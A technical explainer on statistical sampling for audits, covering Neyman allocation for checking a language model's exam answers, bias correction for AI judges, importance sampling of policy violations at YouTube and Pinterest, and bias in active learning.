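An auditor with B labels has to decide how many, nⱼ, to give each band j. Both standard allocations minimise a sum of the form Σ aⱼ/nⱼ while keeping Σ nⱼ = B. One more label in band j reduces the sum by about aⱼ/nⱼ². At the best allocation this reduction must be the same in every band, because otherwise moving a label from one band to another would lower the sum. So nⱼ must be proportional to √aⱼ.

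To minimise the variance, set aⱼ = Wⱼ²Sⱼ² (ignoring the correction for finite bands). This gives Neyman allocation:

nⱼ = B × Wⱼ Sⱼ / Σ Wₖ Sₖ

Neyman allocation gives more labels to large bands and to bands where the error rate is closer to 50%. In the running example, the uncertain outputs are 10% of the total but would get 27% of the labels, because their standard deviation S is 0.46, compared with 0.14 for the confident outputs.

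Proportional allocation, nⱼ = B × Wⱼ, minimises a different quantity. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the error rates in the bands, limits the chance that the estimate misses by ε or more to

2 exp(−2ε² / Σ Wⱼ²/nⱼ)

The bound is smallest when Σ Wⱼ²/nⱼ is smallest, so aⱼ = Wⱼ² and nⱼ is proportional to Wⱼ. Proportional allocation therefore requires no guess about where the errors are. However, the guarantee is very conservative. With 200 labels, it only limits the chance of a miss of five points or more to below 74%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 738 labels.

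Neyman allocation depends on Sⱼ, which is unknown before the audit. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage solution. Reviewers first check ten answers from each band, and the results determine how to divide the remaining labels. The calculation adds half an error and half a correct answer to each band's pilot counts, because otherwise a band with no errors in its first ten answers would have an estimated Sⱼ of zero and receive no more labels.

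Pooling the labels from the two stages would bias the estimated error rate downward. If the pilot happens to find no errors in a band where errors are rare, that band gets few further labels, so the pilot's zero has a large weight in the band's average. If the pilot does find an error, the band gets many more labels, which dilute the pilot's high error rate. The unbiased method counts the pilot's errors without scaling them, and scales up the second sample to represent only the answers that the pilot did not cover.

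### The audit of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits for each allocation and measured the typical error as the root of the mean squared error. For comparison, a simple random sample of 200 answers that ignores confidence has a standard error of

√(0.8054 × 0.1946 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The last column of the table converts each result into the size of simple random sample that would be equally precise.

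| Allocation of 200 labels | Typical error (points) | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number per band | 4.56 | 75 |
| Simple random, no bands | 2.8 | 200 |
| Proportional | 2.46 | 250 |
| Ideal Neyman | 2.41 | 260 |

Proportional allocation improved precision about as much as 50 extra labels would have. In the split above, the bands accounted for only about a fifth of the spread between right and wrong answers. Ideal Neyman allocation, which used the answer key to find each Sⱼ, improved precision by the equivalent of only about ten more labels. A real auditor would have to use some labels on a pilot to approach even that small gain.

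Giving each confidence band the same number of labels was much worse than ignoring confidence. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were in one or two bands, and equal allocation put most of the labels in the other bands. All the allocations gave nearly unbiased estimates, so a company that ran one audit with equal allocation would have to calculate the variance to notice that it had wasted more than half its labels.

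### What the audit misses among the most confident answers

An audit can measure overall accuracy well but reveal very little about confident errors. The following breakdown of the 8,000 answers is invented, but its error counts add up to GPT-5.5's 1,557, and it gives roughly the sampling errors that Choi and colleagues report.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
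|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or less | 1,000 | 682 | 68% | 25 | 36 |
| 81–98% | 5,000 | 835 | 17% | 125 | 143 |
| 99–100% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 50 | 21 |

With proportional allocation, the overall error rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. But the 50 labels in the top band will contain no errors 36% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 6% on the band's error rate. If they contain one error, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, which is anywhere from one error to more than 200 in the whole band.

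This uncertainty hardly affects the overall estimate, because the top band contributes only about 4% of its variance. Neyman allocation therefore cuts the band's labels to 21, which makes the overall estimate slightly more precise and the top band's estimate less precise. A sample of 21 would contain no errors about two times in three, and the upper limit on the band's error rate would then be about 13%. The best allocation for the overall estimate is thus a poor one for finding out whether the confident answers can safely go unchecked.

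Estimating the top band's error rate to within two percentage points takes about 170 labels, and estimating it to within one point takes about 550. (The required sample is n₀/(1 + n₀/N), where n₀ = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 753 for the one-point margin and N is 2,000.) Those 550 checks would catch about 11 errors. The same reviewers would catch about 375 by checking 550 answers with a stated confidence of 80% or less.

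How many other errors reviewers miss because of the audit depends on what they would otherwise have checked. If they already check all 1,000 of the least confident answers, the audit takes time only from the middle band, where 550 random checks would catch about 92 errors. Reviewers who work down from the least confident answer miss even fewer, because the audit replaces the last checks on their list, which find the fewest errors. Comparing the audit with checks of the average doubtful answer overstates this loss.

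A company can also spread the work over time by auditing a few confident answers each day and combining the results. This works only while the model and the kinds of questions stay much the same.

### Replacing human labels with a corrected AI judge

Another way to save on human labels is to have a second model judge the answers. Its verdicts cost far less than human ones, but the share of answers it accepts is not the share that are right. If the judge accepts a fraction s of right answers and a fraction a of wrong ones, and the true accuracy is θ, then the share it accepts is

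q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − a)/(s − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Human reviewers are still needed to measure s and a on answers known to be right or wrong.

Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which gives 56 pairs on each test. As a judge on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and its verdicts were correct 70.0% of the time. Those figures imply that it accepted about 59% of the answers when only about 41% were right. The correction recovers the 41%, but the corrected estimate is less precise.

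To see the price, consider how a small mistake in each input changes θ. A mistake in q is divided by s − a. A mistake in s is multiplied by θ/(s − a), and a mistake in a by (1 − θ)/(s − a). If people measure s on n₁ right answers and a on n₀ wrong ones, and the judge rates M answers, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term of the variance. The other two depend on human labels, and all three grow when the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro, s − a is 0.442, so dividing by its square multiplies the variance by about five. The pooled figures imply that, even with unlimited verdicts, an audit using the judge would need about four times as many human labels as a simple random audit of the same precision.

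Only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro, and none on MMMU-Pro, needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit. Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of GPT-5.5 agreed with the answer key 84% of the time, but using them would have required four times as many human labels as the random audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct just as often without providing any information. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 31% fewer human labels than the random audit.

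The verdicts also cost money. At October 2026 prices, the best pair was cheaper than a simple random audit if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five pairs, the break-even price ranged from $0.34 to $21.55. Where an expert's label costs several dollars, most of the six pairs would still save money.

The comparison favours the judge because it leaves out the checks needed to find the wrong answers used to measure a. At GPT-5.5's overall error rate, reviewers would have to check about five random answers to find each wrong one, and in a confident group with a 2% error rate, about 50. Collecting 30 confident errors would therefore take around 1,500 checks, by which point the reviewers would have measured the group's error rate directly.

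### When the judge and the model share mistakes

Errors are plentiful among the uncertain outputs, but measuring a only on those errors assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept a confident error. This assumption may be false, because a judge and a model that learned the same misconception could both be confident in the same wrong answer. Choi and colleagues' method requires calibration examples that represent the right and wrong answers under evaluation, but they did not test what happens when the examples are unrepresentative.

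Suppose that, among the uncertain outputs in the running example, a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of errors. Among the 9,000 confident outputs, it still accepts 95% of right answers, but it accepts 80% of errors because it shares many of the model's misconceptions. It therefore accepts 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 94.7% of the confident outputs. With a = 0.30 from the uncertain outputs, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.54%, or about 42 hidden errors instead of 180. More verdicts from the same judge would make this wrong estimate look more precise. If the judge accepted confident errors as often as right answers, s − a would be zero for the confident outputs, and the judge's verdicts would contain no information about their error rate.

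Even without shared mistakes, the correction is sensitive to small changes in s when errors are rare. If the calibration sample had given an estimate of 94% for s instead of 95%, the estimated error rate in this example would have been −1.1%.

A safer design uses a random human audit to correct the judge's verdicts, or uses the verdicts only to form strata. Shared mistakes then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

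Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Choi and colleagues show that the same formula can correct for them. If reviewers are known to miss a quarter of errors and raise no false alarms, an average estimate of 135 hidden errors becomes 135/0.75 = 180. Their version for stratified audits assumes that reviewers are equally reliable in every confidence band. But a wrong answer plausible enough to convince the model may also convince a reviewer, and then the correction is too small for confident answers, where it matters most. Measuring reviewers' reliability separately on those answers requires repeated checks or an expert panel, which Choi and colleagues recommend including in the cost of a label.

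## YouTube and Pinterest: weighting samples chosen by a risk score

GPT-5.5 got about one exam question in five wrong, so even a small random sample of its answers contained plenty of errors. Rule-breaking content on a large platform is much rarer. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, reports that about 0.18% of views on YouTube in early 2021 went to videos that broke its rules. (Google commissioned and paid for this assessment by Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, who did not have access to the underlying data or code.)

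Prevalence is the share of views that go to content breaking a rule. If item j has Cⱼ views, and Yⱼ is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, prevalence is

Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

One video with a million views therefore counts as much as a million videos with one view each. Platforms use risk scores to find content to remove or send to reviewers, so a confident error here is a violation that received a low score. Prevalence is close to a hidden failure rate weighted by views, though it also includes views of content that the platform removed later.

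Removal counts can't measure prevalence. YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million videos in the first quarter of 2021, but that number would rise if people uploaded more violating videos or if detection improved, and it doesn't measure the violations still up. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* announced the view-based figure as an addition to these counts.

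User reports have a different gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It notes that people who seek out forbidden content don't report it, and that rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

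Prevalence depends on what the platform counts as a violation. Google's *Transparency Report* excludes spam from YouTube's figure, and YouTube notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the figure in 2025.

### Why uniform sampling costs so much

Barnett assessed a method that Yi Liu had explained two years earlier on a blog by Google data scientists. Liu's rule in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* is that a relative error of 20% requires about 100 violations in the sample. The count of a rare event varies by roughly its square root, so a count of x has a relative margin of 1.96/√x, which is 19.6% for x = 100.

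Finding 100 violations takes about 100,000 reviews at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about 56,000 at YouTube's 0.18%, and ten million for a policy violated in one of every 100,000 views. Liu reports that uniform samples usually contained no violations of the rarer policies.

### The best sampling distribution

Importance sampling draws likely violations more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. Let p(v) be video v's share of all views, q(v) the chance that a single draw picks it, and f(v) 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. After n draws, the estimated prevalence is

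(1/n) Σ f(vᵢ) p(vᵢ)/q(vᵢ)

This is a close relative of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for draws that can pick the same video twice. Its variance is

(1/n) [Σ f(v) p(v)²/q(v) − μ²]

where μ is the true prevalence and the sum runs over all videos. Only the sum depends on q. The variance would be zero if q were proportional to f(v)p(v), but anyone who could draw that sample would already know every violation.

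Liu therefore replaces f(v) with g(v), the violation rate among videos with the same score. The task is then to minimise Σ g(v)p(v)²/q(v) while the probabilities q(v) add up to 1. By the same argument as for Neyman allocation, g(v)p(v)²/q(v)² must be equal for every video at the minimum. This gives

q(v) ∝ p(v) √g(v)

If one group of views has a 4% violation rate and another has a rate of 0.01%, a view from the first group is 400 times as likely to be a violation, but the best design samples it only 20 times as often.

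Post-stratification improves the estimate further. As in the stratified exam audit, it weights each score band's violation rate by the band's known share of views. The best q is then proportional to p(v)√(g(v)(1 − g(v))), which is Neyman allocation again. When violations are rare, this rule is almost the same as the one without post-stratification.

Both rules need g, which nobody knows in advance. Developers often train a classifier on a sample with extra violations, so its scores tend not to match actual violation rates. Liu suggests estimating g from past reviews, but this can fail in the same way as the pilot samples in the exam audit. A low-score band with no violations so far could receive no further reviews, and later violations there would go unnoticed.

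### What the extra finds are worth

Liu reports that the method more than tripled the number of violations in YouTube's samples, while narrowing the intervals by just over 30%. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a uniform sample would need about twice as many labels to narrow the intervals that much.

An example by Barnett shows why. By 2021, YouTube was using four score bands plus a fifth group for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. People reviewed thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube reset the split between groups each day, using the previous 90 days of results. Barnett applied this allocation to 4,000 reviews of an invented population with a prevalence of 0.2%. The last column can be calculated from the others.

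| Risk group | Share of views | Violation rate | Reviews | Expected violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The sample contains about 24 violations, compared with 8 in a uniform sample of the same size. Its standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for the uniform sample. A uniform sample would have to be about 6,900 to match it. The lowest-risk group accounts for 4% of the violations found, but a fifth of all violating views and just over half of the variance. Most of the extra violations come from groups that were not the main source of uncertainty.

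Finer bands add little. Barnett split the four score bands into eight, and the standard error fell only to 0.052.

### Intervals that are too narrow

In Barnett's example, a day's sample has a 35% chance of containing no violations from the lowest-risk group. On such days, the estimate averages 0.16% instead of 0.20%. It also looks more precise, with a standard error of about 0.037 percentage points instead of 0.054, because the usual variance formula assigns zero variance to a group with no observed violations.

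Liu found the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 reviews. When the sample from the low-risk group contained no violations, the computed standard error was on average 40% too small. Importance sampling makes this worse because it takes fewer reviews from the groups where violations are already rare.

In another simulation, with data resembling YouTube's, the usual symmetric intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Standard corrections add a few imaginary violations and harmless items to the counts, but this makes the estimate too high when violations are very rare. Liu chose the stratified Wilson interval, which adjusts the imaginary counts in each band to the width of the overall interval. It was slightly too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

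Averaging over a 91-day quarter also narrows the margin. The lowest-risk group in Barnett's example would yield about 95 violations in that time, and the margin for the whole estimate would be about 0.011 points. YouTube published a margin of 0.010.

Barnett argues that small samples are highly accurate where the violation rate is very low. That is true of absolute error, but a platform needs a large sample to know that the rate is very low.

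### Defensive mixtures

A low-score violation with an inclusion probability of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the estimated number of violating views. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 views a day and can review 10,000 of them. Low-score videos get 950,000 views and high-score videos get 50,000, and each group includes 1,000 violating views. The platform relies heavily on the score, so it reviews 950 low-score views and 9,050 high-score ones.

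The low-score reviews find one violation on average. If they find none, the estimate is about 1,000 violating views, half the true number. It rises to about 2,000 if they find one and about 3,000 if they find two. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can even give infinite variance.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes always drawing a fraction λ of the sample from the target distribution, which here means in proportion to views. The rest comes from the score-based design q:

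q_λ(v) = λp(v) + (1 − λ)q(v)

Because q_λ(v) is at least λp(v), the ratio p(v)/q_λ(v) can't exceed 1/λ. In the example, a uniform sample would give every view a weight of 100, so with λ = 0.3 no weight can exceed 333.

| Sampling design | Expected violations found | Added by each low-score find | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 100 | 445 |
| Mostly high-score views | 182 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
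| Same, with λ = 0.3 | 133 | 270 | 525 |
| Same, with λ = 0.5 | 101 | 182 | 436 |
| Square-root rule | 46 | 117 | 376 |

The design that finds the most violations gives the least precise estimate. It finds nine times as many violations as a uniform sample, but its standard error is more than twice as large. A defensive mixture finds somewhat fewer violations and recovers most of the lost precision. The square-root rule does best, but only because the platform in this version knows both violation rates.

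The mixture limits the variance of the estimate when the platform has those rates wrong. Hesterberg proves that in large samples, the variance of a weighted average is at most 1/λ times the variance of an average from an ordinary random sample, however poorly q is chosen. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Liu recommends the same range for YouTube, where uploaders may learn to make videos that score low.

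### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest's system covers every item that had at least one view that day. Its safety models supply a risk score s, and an item without a score gets the day's median. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views. The chance that a draw picks the item is p = w/Σw. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores matter, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps p above zero when the score is zero, as positivity requires.

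The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator then gives the prevalence as

Σ (CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ)

with both sums running over the sample. The top estimates violating views and the bottom estimates all views, apart from a factor that cancels. With ν = γ = 1, each item's weight Cᵢ/pᵢ is proportional to 1/(s + ε), so an item with a score of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

The system can also draw without replacement, so that no item appears twice, and use approximate inclusion probabilities. Liu warns that this can bias the estimate when a few very popular items account for a large share of views.

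The constant ε works like a defensive mixture, because the Cε part of the weight draws items in proportion to views. With ν = 1, the equivalent λ is ε/(s̄ + ε), where s̄ is the average of s^γ over all views. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, ε is one millionth and s̄ is about 0.2 when γ = 1, so λ is about 1 in 200,000. Raising λ to 0.1, the low end of Hesterberg's range, would take an ε of about 0.02. For real policies, Dobi and colleagues advise setting ε below the lowest observed score, so it can't do much to limit the weights there either.

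To show how much precision unequal weights cost, the dashboards report the effective sample size,

(Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

where aᵢ = Cᵢ/pᵢ. If 99 of 100 items have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199²/10,099, or about 4. In the example of the platform with 1,000,000 views, the design that relies heavily on the score has an effective sample size of about 1,050 from 10,000 reviews. That would be a useful warning, since its 182 finds look like a success.

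### Labels from a language model

A language model labels the sampled items, following written instructions that experts have reviewed. It typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. Before launch, its results must be close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities, and the team periodically retests the model on items that experts have labelled.

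False positives are the main danger. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. Dobi and colleagues can correct for known error rates, but they usually publish the uncorrected figure and correct it only when the errors are large enough to matter.

They say the model's accuracy is within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is within about 0.5%. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report the same two gaps for GPT-4.1 on adult content, along with a false-positive rate 20 percentage points above a single reviewer's. Their test set had similar numbers of violating and harmless items and many borderline cases, so the false-positive rate on ordinary content is probably far lower. Still, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar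 false-positive rate. A later majority vote of three models had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below a single reviewer's in one policy area and 0.6 points above it in another.

When prevalence shifts enough to trigger an alert, the team reruns the labelling and sends the apparent violations with the most influence on the estimate to experts. This is a sensible check on false alarms, but the experts don't review low-score violations that the language model wrongly passed, even though one such error may have lowered the estimate a great deal.

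### What the rise in violations found shows

Over a year of daily runs, using the score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three unnamed policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone with the same number of labels.

These factors have a simple meaning. With ν = γ = 1 and a negligible ε, draws are proportional to Cs, so violations make up ΣCsY/ΣCs of the draws on average. Dividing by the prevalence, ΣCY/ΣC, gives

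rise = average score of violating views / average score of all views

A rise of 11.4 therefore means that violating views have 11.4 times the average score. Low-score violations hardly affect this ratio. If a tenth of the violating views in that area scored near zero and the rest kept the same average, the rise would still be about 10.3.

Compared with sampling by views alone, weighting by the score as well multiplies an item's chance in each draw by s/s̄. This factor is above 1 only for items with above-average scores, so all of the extra finds must come from those items. An item with a tenth of the average score is a tenth as likely to be drawn, so the same number of labels gives less information about low-score violations.

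This trade-off can still be worthwhile if most violating views have high scores. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, setting γ to 1 instead of 0 raised violations from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample and made the interval about 46% narrower. For production, they report the increases in violations but not the matching changes in interval width or the scores of the violations found, so readers can't tell whether those estimates became more precise.

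The simulation also shows that finding many violations doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. With γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, and the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of labels. The imprecision comes mostly from the denominator of the ratio estimator, where an occasional harmless item with a tiny score adds a very large weight. The numerator is stable because nearly all the simulated violations have high scores.

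Hesterberg had already found this weakness. In a test that estimated a 1% probability from 40 draws, the ratio estimate had about 60 times the mean squared error of the version that divides by n, or about three times with a 10% defensive mixture. Pinterest logs exact view counts, so it could avoid the problem by dividing by the true total. Its method already allows this for breakdowns such as prevalence by country.

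### Missing verdicts

A platform that wants to remove bad content quickly will review high-score items first, so when it calculates prevalence, most of the items still missing verdicts will have low scores.

If half of the 2,098 lowest-risk reviews in Barnett's example are unfinished, dividing the weighted total by the 2,951 completed reviews gives an average estimate of 0.24%, because violations from the riskier groups now make up too much of the sample. Dividing by the planned 4,000 gives 0.18%, because it counts every unfinished review as harmless. Post-stratification gives the correct 0.20%, because it calculates each group's rate from its completed reviews and weights the rates by each group's known share of views.

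This works only if, within each group, violations are as likely to have a verdict as harmless videos. Liu points out that confirming a violation may take extra steps. If reviewers have finished all the harmless videos but only 80% of the violations, the estimate will be about 20% too low, and reweighting by score cannot correct this. The remedy is to wait for the verdicts. YouTube waits 14 days after the end of a quarter.

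### Does score drift only widen the interval?

Scores become less informative when content changes or uploaders learn to avoid detection. Dobi and colleagues argue that this drift widens intervals but doesn't bias the estimate. In a simulation, they kept the violations the same and made the scores worse at separating them from harmless items. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the interval widened by 27% with moderate drift and 63% with severe drift. The effective sample size stayed flat or rose slightly, because it depends on the weights of all sampled items and not on how many are violations.

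The claim about bias is correct as long as every item's sampling probability is known and positive, apart from the small bias that any ratio estimator has. But the simulation measured the interval's width by repeating the sampling 500 times. A platform has only one sample a day and must estimate the width from it, and low-score violations make that estimate unreliable.

Suppose the platform with 1,000,000 views a day, which relies heavily on the score, starts with no low-score violations. Uploaders then find a way to add 1,000 low-score violating views, which doubles the true total from 1,000 to 2,000. On 37% of days, the sample contains none of the new violations, so the estimate stays near 1,000, with a computed margin of only about 130. The interval on those days is no wider than before and falls far below the true total, even though the estimates are right on average over many days.

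The simulated drift was also fairly mild. Before the drift, more than half of the harmless items scored below 0.2, but almost no violations did. Even under severe drift, only about 8% of violations scored that low. A test in which a sizeable share of violations scored near zero would be more informative about confident errors.

When Pinterest updates its risk model, it compares estimates based on the old and new scores, and can add a third estimate that ignores scores. So far, the updates have changed interval widths modestly without shifting the estimates. The third estimate is the most useful check because the old and new models may give low scores to the same violations.

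Barnett expects YouTube's daily reallocation to limit the damage from drift, since a low-score band would get more reviews if more violations were found there. That should work for YouTube's overall rate if even the lowest-risk group yields about one violation a day. For a policy that is violated much less often, reviewers might find no violations in that group for 90 days. Barnett also suggests considering a 30-day window, which would respond faster but contain even fewer violations from low-score bands.

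Drift can cause bias when scores replace labels altogether. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use calibrated scores to estimate prevalence in about 100 Pinterest experiments a day, because labelling each one would cost too much. If an experiment changes the violation rate among items with a given score, the calibration no longer fits. In about 300 audits, their 95% intervals contained the estimate from language-model labels 92% of the time. This suggests that the two methods largely agree, but both could still miss the same violations.

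## Active learning: what a learner misses when it labels only what it doubts

Pinterest and YouTube collect labels to measure how common violations are. Developers also collect labels to train classifiers, and there too a model's score often decides which examples people look at. In active learning, a program selects examples from a large unlabelled pool, people label them, and the classifier retrains on the answers. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes a typical method, uncertainty sampling, in roughly these steps:

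1. Label a few examples chosen at random.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
3. Label the example closest to the classifier's boundary, where its prediction is least certain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Labeling only the doubtful examples can save many labels. If the examples lie on a line, with negatives on the left and positives on the right, precisely locating the point where the labels switch might take a million random labels. A binary search takes about 20, because each label halves the stretch where the switch could be. This only works if there is a single switch.

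### The overlooked group

In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show what can go wrong when the labels switch more than once along a line. Their data form four groups on the line. The classifier must use a single threshold, classifying everything to its left as negative and everything to its right as positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Threshold from uncertainty sampling | Best threshold |
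|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | negative | right | right |
| Overlooked | 5% | positive | wrong | right |
| Centre | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | right | left half wrong |
| Far right | 45% | positive | right | right |
| Error rate | | | 5% | 2.5% |

An initial sample of 10 random examples has a 60% chance of containing nothing from the overlooked group. If the sample comes only from the two large groups, the first threshold falls near the middle of the line, inside the centre group. The next example to be labelled is the one closest to that threshold, so it comes from the centre group, as does every later one. The threshold settles where the labels switch inside the centre group and stays there however many more labels people add. The best threshold, which lies between the far-left and overlooked groups, has half the error rate.

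The classifier is confidently wrong about every example in the overlooked group. The group lies far from the threshold, where the classifier's confidence is high, so the labelling rule never selects from it. The final threshold classifies every labelled example correctly, so a developer who tested it on those examples would find an error rate of zero. If the developer instead labelled 60 examples chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance of including at least one from the overlooked group.

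In the running example, the model was fixed, and the review policy's only effect was to leave 180 errors uncounted. Here the missing labels also cause the errors, because training on those labels would have moved the classifier's threshold.

A learner can avoid the trap by considering every plausible threshold instead of only the current best. Dasgupta describes algorithms that request a label whenever the classifiers that are still plausible disagree about an example. After an initial sample from the two large groups, any threshold between them is still plausible. These thresholds disagree about the overlooked group, so people will label some of it.

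This caution reduces the number of labels saved when no classifier is perfect. Suppose the best available classifier has error rate ν, and the goal is to come within ε of that rate. In hard cases, the number of labels any active method needs grows as ν²/ε², compared with ν/ε² when examples are chosen at random. With ν = 2.5%, active learning therefore needs at most about 40 times fewer labels, which is still a large reduction but far smaller than the binary search's million-to-20 ratio.

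### Random draws within clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy, hierarchical sampling, starts by grouping similar unlabeled examples into a tree of clusters. The algorithm then draws random examples from the whole pool for labeling and records the mix of labels in each branch. When a cluster has mixed labels and its branches are purer, the algorithm splits it. It then draws more examples from mixed clusters and fewer from pure ones. When the labeling budget runs out, every example gets the majority label of its cluster, and developers can train any classifier on the result.

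Within a cluster, the draws are random and ignore the distance to any boundary. If the clustering puts the overlooked group together with the far-left group, one in ten draws from that cluster will be positive, so thirty draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one positive. The chance of drawing from a cluster that looks pure falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels it already has, but never reaches zero.

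The guarantee depends on how well the tree's clusters match the labels. Suppose some division of the tree into m clusters would mislabel a share e of the data. If the algorithm draws from clusters in proportion to their size, then with the settings in the experiments its error will very probably be at most 3e + η, where η is a tolerance no smaller than e. The number of labels required grows roughly as m/η. When the match is poor, e is large and the guarantee is of little use. Raw word counts, for example, produced poor clusters of newsgroup posts, so Dasgupta and Hsu had to try other ways of representing the text.

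Favouring mixed clusters can also waste labels. If one cluster is evenly split between two classes and another of the same size has 5% of its points in the minority class, the learner requests ten times as many labels from the first. Those labels don't help if no further split would improve the first cluster, whereas splitting the second might have removed all its errors. Dasgupta and Hsu show that in such cases the error is still at most about twice that of the best division, plus sampling error.

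The method did best at finding rare classes. In a set of 43,500 space shuttle records with seven classes, the smallest class had about six records. The method needed 880 labels to find at least one example of each class, compared with more than 8,000 for random sampling. On handwritten digits, the method did better than uncertainty sampling up to about 2,000 labels and worse after that.

### Weights based on the chance of a query

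Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, apply inverse-probability weighting to training. Examples arrive one at a time. The algorithm gives each one a probability p of being labelled, based on the labels so far, and tosses a coin with that probability. A labelled example then counts 1/p times when the classifier is fitted. The estimated loss of a classifier h after T examples is

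(1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) × loss of h on example t

where Qₜ is 1 if example t was labelled and 0 otherwise. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again, now used to compare candidate classifiers.

If p never falls below some minimum p_min, the estimated losses of all the candidates approach their true values as T grows, and the method converges to the best of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between an estimated and a true loss is no more than

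(√2/p_min) × √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T]

where |H| is the number of candidates. In the example with four groups, the algorithm would keep labelling a few examples from the overlooked group, and each would have a large weight. The price is that the number of labels could be up to 2/p_min² times what ordinary training needs, which is 200 times for p_min = 0.1.

On five benchmark datasets with p_min = 0.1, the method labelled between 40% and 82% of the examples. Its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than with every example labelled.

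Another version has no minimum probability and sets p to the largest difference in loss, over the possible labels, between any two candidates still in contention. If they all make the same prediction for an example, p is zero. This doesn't harm the choice of classifier, because the example would change every candidate's loss equally. But an estimate of the error rate can miss errors that all the candidates share. Suppose 2% of the far-right group were negative and every remaining threshold classified the whole group as positive. The algorithm could still find the best threshold, but it would stop collecting the labels from that group that could reveal those errors.

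### Why ordinary weights fail on a fixed pool

Beygelzimer and colleagues toss a separate coin for each example in a stream to decide whether to label it. In most applications, the developer has a fixed pool and labels examples from it one at a time, without repeats, so each example's probability of being chosen changes with every draw.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derive the correct weights for this case in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. Suppose a pool of N outputs has an unknown average loss R. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. People label M of the outputs. Let Lₘ be the loss of the output chosen in draw m, and qₘ the probability of choosing it in that draw.

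The plain average of the M losses is biased because the selection favours outputs with a high expected loss. In the running example, an average dominated by uncertain outputs would be near 30%, not 4.8%.

The obvious correction is to multiply each loss by 1/(N qₘ). This would work if every draw could choose any output, but draw m can only choose from those that remain. Its weighted loss therefore averages

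R − (1/N) × (sum of the losses already drawn)

which is too low whenever an earlier draw found an error. The Plain Unbiased Risk Estimator (PURE) adds the missing part back. Its term for draw m is

aₘ = Lₘ/(N qₘ) + (1/N) × (sum of the losses already drawn)

Each aₘ is right on average, and so is the mean of all M terms. But an output drawn early is added back into every later term, so it gets more weight than an output drawn later with the same probability.

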